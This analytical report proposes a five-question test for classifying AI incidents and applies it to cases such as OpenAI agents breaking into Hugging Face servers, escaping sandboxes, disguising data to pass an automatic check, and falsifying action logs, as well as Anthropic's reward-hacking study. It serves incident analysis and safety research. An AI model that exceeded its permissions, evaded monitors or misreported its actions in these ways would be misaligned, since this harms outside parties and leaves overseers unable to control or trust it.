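An investigator needs a test that works soon after something goes wrong, when the logs are available but nobody yet understands why the model behaved as it did. The usual candidates for the accident category, "internal use", "misalignment" and "unsafe experiment", cannot define it because each describes something other than whether an event was an accident.

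### Where, why and during what

Internal use describes where an event happened, and misalignment describes why. An unsafe experiment is the work that people were doing at the time.

Suppose a company tests how well an unreleased model can break into computers. Staff set up a practice target on their own network but leave a route to the internet open by mistake. The model struggles with the target and breaks into an outside company's server to look for the answer, much as OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in happened during internal use, the model used means its developers did not want, and the experiment was badly isolated, so all three labels apply. If the company treated them as separate categories, it would either argue about which to choose or count one break-in three times.

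The labels also cover events that are not accidents. An employee who uses an unreleased model to write malware for a friend is misusing it, even though this counts as internal use. The labels miss some accidents too. If an engineer uploads the weights to a public server during routine maintenance, there is no experiment and nothing wrong with the model's aims.

Laboratory investigators treat the place, activity and cause of an incident as separate facts. When a student in Singapore caught SARS, the laboratory, the West Nile virus work and the contaminated samples all mattered to the investigation, but the case was an accident because nobody meant to infect him. An AI incident report can likewise record place, activity and cause in separate fields, and use people's intentions to decide whether the event was an accident.

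### Pathogen, careless worker or disloyal insider

Judging whether an event was intended is simpler in a biology laboratory, where only the people have intentions. An AI agent pursuing a goal may work out that a restriction is in its way, write down a plan to get round it and carry the plan out, which looks more like sabotage than like an accident such as a leaking waste bag.

Under the definition used here, only people's intentions matter, so the break-in above is an accident even if the model pursued it deliberately. How to prevent the next accident depends on what the developer thinks the system resembles, not on this definition.

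If the model is like a pathogen, the model itself is the danger and the remedy is to contain it. The developer runs the agent on machines with no outside connection, limits what enters and leaves, and chooses stricter precautions for more capable models before work starts. These controls have the great advantage of working regardless of the model's aims. Their weakness is that they are designed for a passive danger such as a microbe, whereas an agent can try one exit after another or use a password that staff gave it for a legitimate job. Isolation also interferes more with the work in AI than in biology. Scientists can study a virus in a sealed cabinet, but a model that writes the company's software needs access to the company's code.

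The comparison with a careless worker suits an agent that causes harm without realising it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper from Google DeepMind, give the example of an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it. They call such events mistakes, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on them as on human mistakes. They list four remedies:

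- make the system more capable;
- keep it away from work with extreme stakes;
- use "shields" that verify the safety of its actions;
- introduce it in stages.

If an agent has information that its developer would object to an action and takes it anyway, making the agent more capable worsens the problem, because it gets better at doing what the developer doesn't want. Tests also become less useful, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends.

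Shah and colleagues treat an agent that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes as an "untrusted insider", an idea borrowed from computer security. The developer restricts the agent's access, monitors what it does, and assumes its training may have failed. Unlike in the other comparisons, the developer expects the agent to look for gaps in these controls.

Treating a model like a potentially dishonest employee has problems. Companies deter dishonest staff with dismissal and prosecution, which have no obvious equivalent for a model. Shah and colleagues also warn that training a model on a monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Suspicion of the agent doesn't help when it follows instructions that are wrong. If an engineer with full authority tells it to clear the wrong database, an access check will let the command through. A company that blames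 the model may also fail to investigate who left the route to the internet open.

A developer cannot know beforehand which comparison will fit, and in the example of the practice target all of them fit. A closed network would have stopped the break-in whatever the model's aims, a clearer instruction might have prevented it, and monitoring might have caught it early. It therefore makes sense to combine the controls and keep the comparisons out of the definition of an accident.

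### How earlier writers divided the risks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives a commonly cited definition. Under this definition, an accident occurs when a system built for a task its designer had in mind, perhaps only informally, produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper describes five research problems and sorts them by where in the design process things go wrong.

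- The designer may choose the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for finishing its task may knock over a vase in its path. One that earns reward for an office free of mess may disable its own vision so that it finds none.
- The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot has to guess which stray objects someone would miss, because it cannot ask about every one.
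- The objective may be right while the learning goes wrong. The robot might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or carry habits that suit an office on to a factory floor.

This scheme counts a model's deliberate rule-bending as an accident, because it compares the result with what the designer wanted. When the robot disables its vision to get reward, the designer has still had an accident. The scheme is less useful for simple mistakes. Its definition mentions "implementation errors", but none of the five problems covers an engineer's typing error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks neglect.

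Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, similarly define accidents as harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, and contrast them with misuse. They object that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, so they add a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and competition around a technology. They separate the three perspectives by asking what change would have reduced the risk. Changing a malicious person's motives or access would have reduced a misuse risk, and a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have reduced an accident risk. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behavior would have made little difference to it.

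Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in early 2018 illustrates how competitive pressure can contribute to an accident. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. The crash was an accident, since nobody wanted the death. But if investigators stopped at that label, they would recommend better engineers, who might have made the same choice under the same pressure.

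Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They draw the lines partly by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent, because a hostile person and a hostile AI system call for different defences. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while in a mistake it does not know it is causing harm. Together, these two areas cover most of what Amodei and colleagues called accidents.

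Shah and colleagues give "knowingly" a technical meaning. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic* reasons, which are factors in the model or its training process that the system could in principle predict. *Extrinsic* reasons are factors in its surroundings that the system had no information about. For example, if an AI tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment. A model that praises an argument because the user likes it is misaligned, since the tendency is in the model and may come from training that rewarded agreement. A factor can count as intrinsic even if the model can't explain its own behaviour, as long as researchers could train a detector to find that factor in the model's internal activity.

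This lets researchers investigate the question of purpose, though slowly. Oddly, it also means that if an engineer's typing error corrupts the reward that a model trains on, the result counts as misalignment, because an incorrect reward function is an intrinsic reason. The label doesn't record the engineer's mistake. Shah and colleagues write that their areas overlap, leave gaps and are "not a categorization". They grouped risks that share remedies, which suits a research plan, but a register of incidents needs one main entry for each event.

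*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" more narrowly than any of these, only for harm that happens despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices. It compares such accidents to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft because of a missing hyphen. Under this definition, a company that took no precautions could not have an accident, so the most negligent developers would record the fewest accidents.

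### Whether the word hides negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) thinks people usually hear "accident" in something like this narrow sense. He expects reckless deployment to be the default for any technology whose harms fall on outsiders, unless regulators step in. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better and in some cases did. He thinks "misuse" is no better, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. People are somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objects mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy, which leaves no room for a predictable harm that nobody wanted.

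The best reply is that people are often blamed for accidents. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper, commented on Krueger's post that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and people blame Boeing for them. He thought the word "structural" was more likely to excuse a company, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, recalled that the presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be careless.

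Usage varies between fields. Erich Grunewald said in the same discussion that in aviation an accident is roughly any unplanned and undesired loss, and that engineers there take the risk very seriously. Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are dropping the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. One commenter proposed "recklessness" instead, but Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the risk had nothing to do with them.

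The replies are persuasive about the word "accident", at least in engineering, but Krueger is right that many events fall between blameless accident and deliberate misuse. An incident report can handle these events by using labels that don't assign blame. It can record whether anyone intended the harm, and separately record who knew of the risk and what pressure from deadlines or rivals discouraged them from acting on it.

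Krueger also insists that a known side effect is not an accident, which matches how people ordinarily use the word. If a factory's managers pour waste into a river knowing that it will kill the fish, the deaths are not an accident. A workable rule is that an investigator should treat harm as intended if people knew it would follow and went ahead. If they knew only that it might follow, the event is an accident, though their conduct may still have been disgraceful.

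### Whether biology is a bad guide

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, an online essay, argues that biology is a poor comparison for AI. Pathogens mostly attack bodies, which change little and are increasingly well understood, whereas AI could do damage through computers, courts, markets and infrastructure. Biologists have spent decades reducing laboratory accidents, while most ideas for reducing AI risks are still theoretical. Biologists also have clear rules for safe work and for reporting disease, and they tend to accept the safety rules because their own health depends on them. In AI, according to the essay, it is unclear what anyone should report, and there is no official body to receive reports.

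The complaint about reporting is now dated, since California and the EU define the incidents that developers must report and name the offices that receive the reports. The observation about personal safety has held up better. An engineer who isolates a model badly does not get sick, so AI companies cannot rely on the self-interest that leads people to follow biosafety rules.

A commenter whom the author addresses as Steve gave the most convincing answer. He argued that an analogy can only be good or bad for a particular point, just as you can't say whether two people are alike until you know whether the question is about their hearts or their taste in films. The author accepted that ideal reasoners could keep the similarities and differences apart, but replied that in practice people don't, and end up making claims like "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are".

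In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a more favourable view, calling nuclear, chemical and biological technology a more productive comparison for AI than electricity or the printing press. But they use the biological comparison specifically to argue for keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists. They want AI companies to detect malicious requests, for example, much as DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens. They discuss loss of control under a separate heading. Their argument supports borrowing from biosecurity, but it has little bearing on accidents.

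By Steve's standard, investigators can use biosafety to classify events, but it is a poor guide to predicting them. They can still ask what people intended, who was exposed and whether anything got out, even if an AI agent escapes by a route no microbe could take.

### Five questions, in order

The test below is original to this report, and no company or regulator has adopted it. The role it gives to intention comes from biosafety and from Amodei and colleagues, and its distinction between exposure and release comes from laboratory practice.

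1. Did a person intend the harm? If so, the event is misuse.
2. Did a person take the weights without permission? If so, it is weight theft, even if the thief meant no harm.
3. Did the system exceed its permissions? This separates unauthorised actions from human errors and from harm that a system does within its permissions.
4. Who was exposed? The answer may be staff, contractors, users, outsiders or nobody.
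5. Did the effect leave the developer's control? This separates a contained event from a release.

Whether an event counts as an accident depends on the answers about intention and theft. If both are "no" and the developer's work caused or could have caused harm, the event is an accident in the broad sense that includes near misses. The other answers describe what kind of accident it was and how far it went.

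| Event | Harm intended? | Weights taken? | Permissions exceeded? | Who was exposed? | Left the developer's control? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a model into writing ransomware and spreads it | Yes | No | Possibly | The victims | Yes | Misuse |
| A contractor copies the weights to run the model at home | No | Yes | No | Nobody yet | Yes | Weight theft |
| An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into an outside server | No | No | Yes | The server's owner and users | Yes | Accident |
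| An agent attempts the same break-in and a firewall stops it | No | No | Yes | Nobody | No | Near miss |
| An engineer tells an agent to delete the wrong company files, and it does | No | No | No | Staff | No | Accident |

The question about intention is whether anyone intended the harm that actually happened. If staff order a model to attack a practice target and it attacks a stranger's server, they intended an attack, but not that one. The same rule settles a case that Bensinger raised in the discussion of Krueger's post, in which someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it. Bensinger counts this as an accident, because the person's goal makes no difference once they cannot achieve it. The attempt should still be recorded separately as misuse.

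If an event has several steps, the investigator should ask the questions about each one. An investigator who looked only at the end of the chain would repeat the fault that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found in earlier schemes. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it copy out its own weights. The model's contact with the person is an accident because it is an unauthorised action. The person commits theft by copying the weights, and any attack they later carry out with them is misuse.

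The test is based on permissions rather than misalignment because permissions are easier to establish. An investigator can compare logs of the systems an agent entered with the instructions it was given. Finding out whether misalignment caused the agent's actions may take researchers months, while some laws require a first report within days. If nobody wrote the permissions down, the investigator has to judge what a sensible member of staff would have assumed was allowed, and should report the missing document as one of the causes.

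### OpenAI's sign error of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) briefly describes an accident during training at OpenAI. The researchers were teaching a language model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. Human labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A second model, called a reward model, learned from these choices to predict which text people would prefer, and its score became the reward for the language model.

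A model that pursues such a score without restraint soon writes gibberish. One sample in the paper contains the words "easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's writing departs from that of the original model. They give the ideal result of this training as:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the ideal trained model continues passage x with text y, and ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. The score is r, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal model gives more probability to text that is both natural and highly rated.

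While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. Reversing both had the effect of replacing r with −r in the formula, so the model was trained to write fluent text with the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

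The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the "Andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which a worker can pull to stop the production line. It would let any labeller halt a training run that had gone wrong.

Nobody intended this result, and nobody took the weights. The system stayed within its permissions, since it only wrote text and pursued the reward the code gave it, so an investigator who looked only for unauthorised actions would find nothing. The people exposed were probably the labellers, because the suggested cord would have helped only if they were reading the output while the researchers slept. OpenAI did not report any injury to them or any release of the model. This was therefore an accident caused by human error, with some exposure inside the project and none outside it.

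Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, the same event is misalignment, because the reward function was wrong. Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different fixes. "Human error" suggests checking code changes and giving someone the power to stop the run, while "misalignment" suggests studying a model that had learned exactly what the code rewarded. Isolation and access controls would have made no difference. The comparison with a careless worker fits best, although the carelessness here was by people, not the model.

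Bad data, like bad code, can reverse a reward. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports tests of reward models fine-tuned on just 1,000 pairs of answers. In seven of eight subject areas, including law and home safety, the models scored the harmful answer higher at least 83 per cent of the time. Language models shifted much less after training on the same pairs. This was an experiment on small models, not an accident, but a developer could plausibly get a similar result from a mislabelled batch of data, and checking the code would not reveal the fault.

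### Weights published by mistake

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier AI company copies a model to an online folder for a colleague and sets the folder to "public" by mistake. Nobody intends any harm or steals anything. The model does not exceed its permissions, because it is not running. It is hard to say who is exposed, since that includes anyone a future user of the file might attack.

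The developer has also lost control of the weights, probably permanently. Shah and colleagues note that weights are hard to secure after a public release, and that people who have them can often remove a model's safeguards with further training. Each copy of the weights is as dangerous as the original, whereas the anthrax cloud at Sverdlovsk thinned out as it spread. Given these answers, the event is both an accident and a release.

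Any harm would come later, through the people who download the file. Someone who uses the model to attack a hospital commits misuse, which is a separate event and is classified separately. Someone who realises that the folder should be private and copies the weights for a rival company commits theft. The publication is still an accident in either case, because whether the engineer's mistake counts as one should not depend on who happens to find the folder.

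Biologists might disagree about where to put such a case, because WHO lists loss under biosecurity and inadvertent release under biosafety. The five questions avoid this problem because the question about intention comes before the one about control. The security team would still handle the response by closing the folder, finding out who had opened it and trying to trace the copies. If the access logs show that nobody downloaded the file, the event was a near miss, but the company still needs to fix the folder settings.

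## AI agents that exceed their instructions in training and internal use

An AI agent may take an unauthorised action, such as leaving its test environment, while its developer is training, testing or using it. This is the nearest equivalent in AI development to an organism escaping from a laboratory. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI in 2026 and include an attack on another company, a breach of an Australian government website, and a public post that violated the model's instructions.

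Unlike OpenAI's sign error of 2019 or the accidental publication of weights, these cases involve a model that went beyond what its developer allowed.

### How training can lead to harm that nobody wanted

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face includes a small, harmless example. An agent in training had to edit a post on a practice social media site so that the post showed a particular time. The site had no control for setting the time, so the agent searched the machine it was working on, gave itself full control of it, and changed the time directly. The result met the task's requirements, and the agent got its reward.

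A serious accident can develop in much the same way:

1. The developer sets a task and a way of scoring it. The score usually depends on the result, not on every step the agent took.
2. The agent cannot finish the task in the intended way, perhaps because a tool is missing or a link is dead. OpenAI acknowledges that, at the scale of its training runs, it struggles to make sure that every problem has an intended solution.
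3. The agent tries other methods and finds one that its developer did not foresee.
4. The method earns a high score, so training makes similar behaviour more likely.
5. The developer gives the model harder work, with better tools, wider permissions and more time.
6. The agent meets another obstacle and uses the same kind of method on systems that belong to somebody else.

Neither the developer nor the model has to want any harm for this to happen.

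After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the "chains of thought" (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) from earlier training runs. Cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of the runs behind the research model that carried out most of the attack, agents had probed off-limits systems more often as the run went on. Agents in that model's training had also sent each other unauthorised messages at a fairly steady rate, but the number of more serious messages, such as those sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

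These trends come from OpenAI's own records. The company reports no comparison with a similar model trained only on sound tasks, so the trends can't show how much of the later behaviour came from training. OpenAI also points out that most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code, and that developers often want a model to find shortcuts. A checker that penalised every unexpected method would also penalise good ideas.

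### Anthropic's experiment with cheating

An experiment at Anthropic gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested whether a model that learns reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) on programming tasks also starts to misbehave in other ways.

Researchers took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's training, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to make a program quit early with a code that means "success", so the tests never ran properly.

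The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to do much worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had trained it in. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive in half of its responses, as it planned to appear better aligned than it was.

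After ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results by preventing the model from cheating, by using more varied safety training, or by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last remedy, which they call "inoculation prompting", the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Their explanation is that the model had come to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, and permission to cheat weakened that association.

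The researchers gave the model instructions for cheating and picked tasks where the cheats would work. The study shows that cheating can lead to sabotage, but not how often this would happen in a normal training run. It still gives developers a reason to care about cheating that is harmless by itself, such as faking a test result in a practice program.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure everything the models could do.

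Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks it used. Those 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the set, made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use. They estimate that the research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

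OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They divided up the work of finding a general way to cheat. One agent became an organiser and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

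About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and contacted the company the next day.

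### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) similarly reports that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, and to fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

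If Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around such a check, though OpenAI had not set one up.

Their explanation fits the evidence better, since agents that already had the flags had little reason to steal them. But the evidence is not fully reliable, because the three of them had far too much material to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse most of it. They found that it made mistakes and was often too charitable to the agents it reviewed, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

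The agents' goal doesn't affect whether the event was an accident, but it does affect how to prevent another one. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they were trying to deceive a scorer, hiding the answers would not help much, and OpenAI would do better to remove impossible tasks and not penalize an agent for reporting that it is stuck.

Observers also disagree about how much the agents understood. Fortune's article suggests that the models did not know they were hacking, and quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. An agent might not want to damage anything and still know that it has no permission to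 be there. An untrusted insider is therefore a better comparison than a careless worker. However, agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions were misaligned with OpenAI's goal, which was to measure an ability. But the agents were pursuing a passing score, which the test appeared to reward.

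### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

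Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the managers who handled incidents did not realise in early July how significant the message board was.

The earlier warnings do not make the attack intentional. Staff knew that agents were breaking rules inside the company, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone knew the agents would attack an outsider. Under the rule given earlier, harm that people knew only as a possibility is still accidental, though their conduct may deserve blame. An incident report should record that staff had seen the warnings, because this part of the case most resembles a laboratory continuing to work after someone finds a leak.

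OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may well be rare, but OpenAI's timeline shows similar behaviour from May onwards, and its agents also exceeded their permissions in other kinds of work.

### A result posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a general-purpose model that the company had built to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. A small number of staff were using the model inside the company.

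In one internal evaluation, the model had to improve the training of a small language model under the rules of a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. It found a substantial improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions told entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its test environment blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent about an hour looking for a way out, found one, and posted the result.

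This case started with two conflicting sets of instructions, an ordinary human mistake. A new employee might also have posted the result in the wrong place, but would probably have asked someone when blocked. The model instead treated getting past the block as part of its task.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the idea, and six later record-setting submissions cited it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, while another company was testing the model on the same contest. The result was harmless and arguably useful, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a dangerous method or a customer's data.

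In another case, the long-horizon model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automatic check blocked it, it disguised what it was sending and got past the check. Its comments to the user openly described this. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time is not enough for such a model, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each one looks acceptable. The company paused internal use, added a monitor that watches whole sessions, and then restored limited access. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better.

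### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into files on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the agent was researching public spending on medical care. When the website refused a request for information, the agent found a way around the refusal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said the files contained combined statistics, not individual patients' records.

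Press accounts differ on whether this happened in training or in testing. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls it a "training exercise", but also attributes to OpenAI the explanation that the models were looking for information during an evaluation. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних* (2026), describes an internal evaluation and gives the date as 18 June. An evaluation is more likely, because BOL News attributes that account to the company. In either case, OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes, and no customer was involved.

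In this case OpenAI had asked its models to look up some figures, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. In the ExploitGym tests, by contrast, one could argue that it had asked its models to attack something and they attacked the wrong thing. A company that takes special precautions only for cybersecurity tests would not have applied them to this work.

BOL News reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported delays and worries in Canberra, based on emails and text messages.

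### The training run of 20 September

The agent in the September case was being trained to search for information. It had to use a stored copy of the web to find something out about a person who had written a blog post. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) relays OpenAI's account. The search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent guessed that its task came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's questions in the stored copy, and searched them for the answer. When that failed, it found a way to contact a chatbot outside the company. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. It included clues from the task in 14 of them and used the other four to ask for ways to reach more of the internet.

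This case does not fully fit the six steps above, because the scoring was correct. OpenAI said that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". A penalty makes behaviour rarer over many attempts, but it comes after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the attempt being penalised. Developers should therefore expect some bad attempts during training even when every task is sound, and will need to contain them.

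The safeguards also failed in part when the agent got out. Monitoring raised an alert, and OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. After the sign error in 2019, seven years earlier, OpenAI's researchers had wanted a cord that anyone could pull to stop a run.

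Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones. The immediate consequences were certainly smaller, but OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI ended the run for good and paused most other work with its most capable models.

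### Harm inside the company

Hugging Face and the Australian government could complain about what happened to them, but if an agent harms its developer's own work, there may be no outsider to notice. The agent could leave a weakness in the company's code, distort the evidence that a model is safe, or affect the training of a later model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, where almost no rules apply. Its main concerns are that a company could gradually lose control of a misaligned system it uses for AI research, and that a small group could use powerful internal systems to gain power that nobody outside can see or check. By the test used here, the loss of control would be an accident and the power grab would be misuse, even though both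 could involve the same model.

Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 considers several ways a model could do lasting harm from inside the company, such as putting less effort into safety research than into other work, planting a hidden flaw that helps a later misaligned model, or tampering with the data used to train its successors. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* makes only modest claims about how well its safeguards would work against pervasive misalignment, which is fair because a company can't easily know how much sabotage it has missed.

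Wijk and colleagues found some evidence that agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with the records of their own actions. At least a fifth of the agents they studied had shown clear interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler falsification, because a good forgery would be hard to detect.

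OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI has a separate record that the outside reviewers did not use. An independent check of that record would settle the matter, and would be worth doing because every later claim about the incident depends on the logs.

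Misbehaviour by earlier agents also appears to have harmed a later model. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the July attack had trained while agents already had an unofficial message board and unauthorised internet access. Agents sometimes learned to use such channels in training, and training then reinforced the habit. Nobody planned for this misbehaviour to become part of the later model's training environment, and no outsider could have seen it happen. OpenAI eventually stopped work on the research model and on models derived from it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the model had affected OpenAI's products less directly, for example by producing training data for them.

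Even harm to outsiders can go unnoticed for a while, especially on a website that few people visit. In September 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

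### Classifying the cases

The table applies the five questions to these events. The last row combines the falsified records with the effect on later training because both stayed inside OpenAI.

| Event | Harm intended? | Weights taken? | Permissions exceeded? | Who was exposed? | Left the developer's control? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | No | Yes | Hugging Face, its users and other outside services | Yes | Accident |
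| Result posted on GitHub | No | No | Yes | Nobody, as it turned out | Yes | Near miss |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | No | No | Yes | An Australian government agency | Yes | Accident |
| Training run of 20 September | No | No | Yes | Nobody, as far as is known | Yes | Near miss |
| Falsified records and habits passed on through training | No | No | Yes | OpenAI's staff, and possibly users of later models | No | Accident |

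In two of the near misses, containment failed completely. The agent got past the barrier and happened to do nothing harmful, whereas people often use "near miss" for something that a barrier stopped at the last moment. A company that counts only harm would rank the GitHub post below an internal mistake that deleted a day's work, but the post is probably more serious for planning purposes because it showed that the model could get out.

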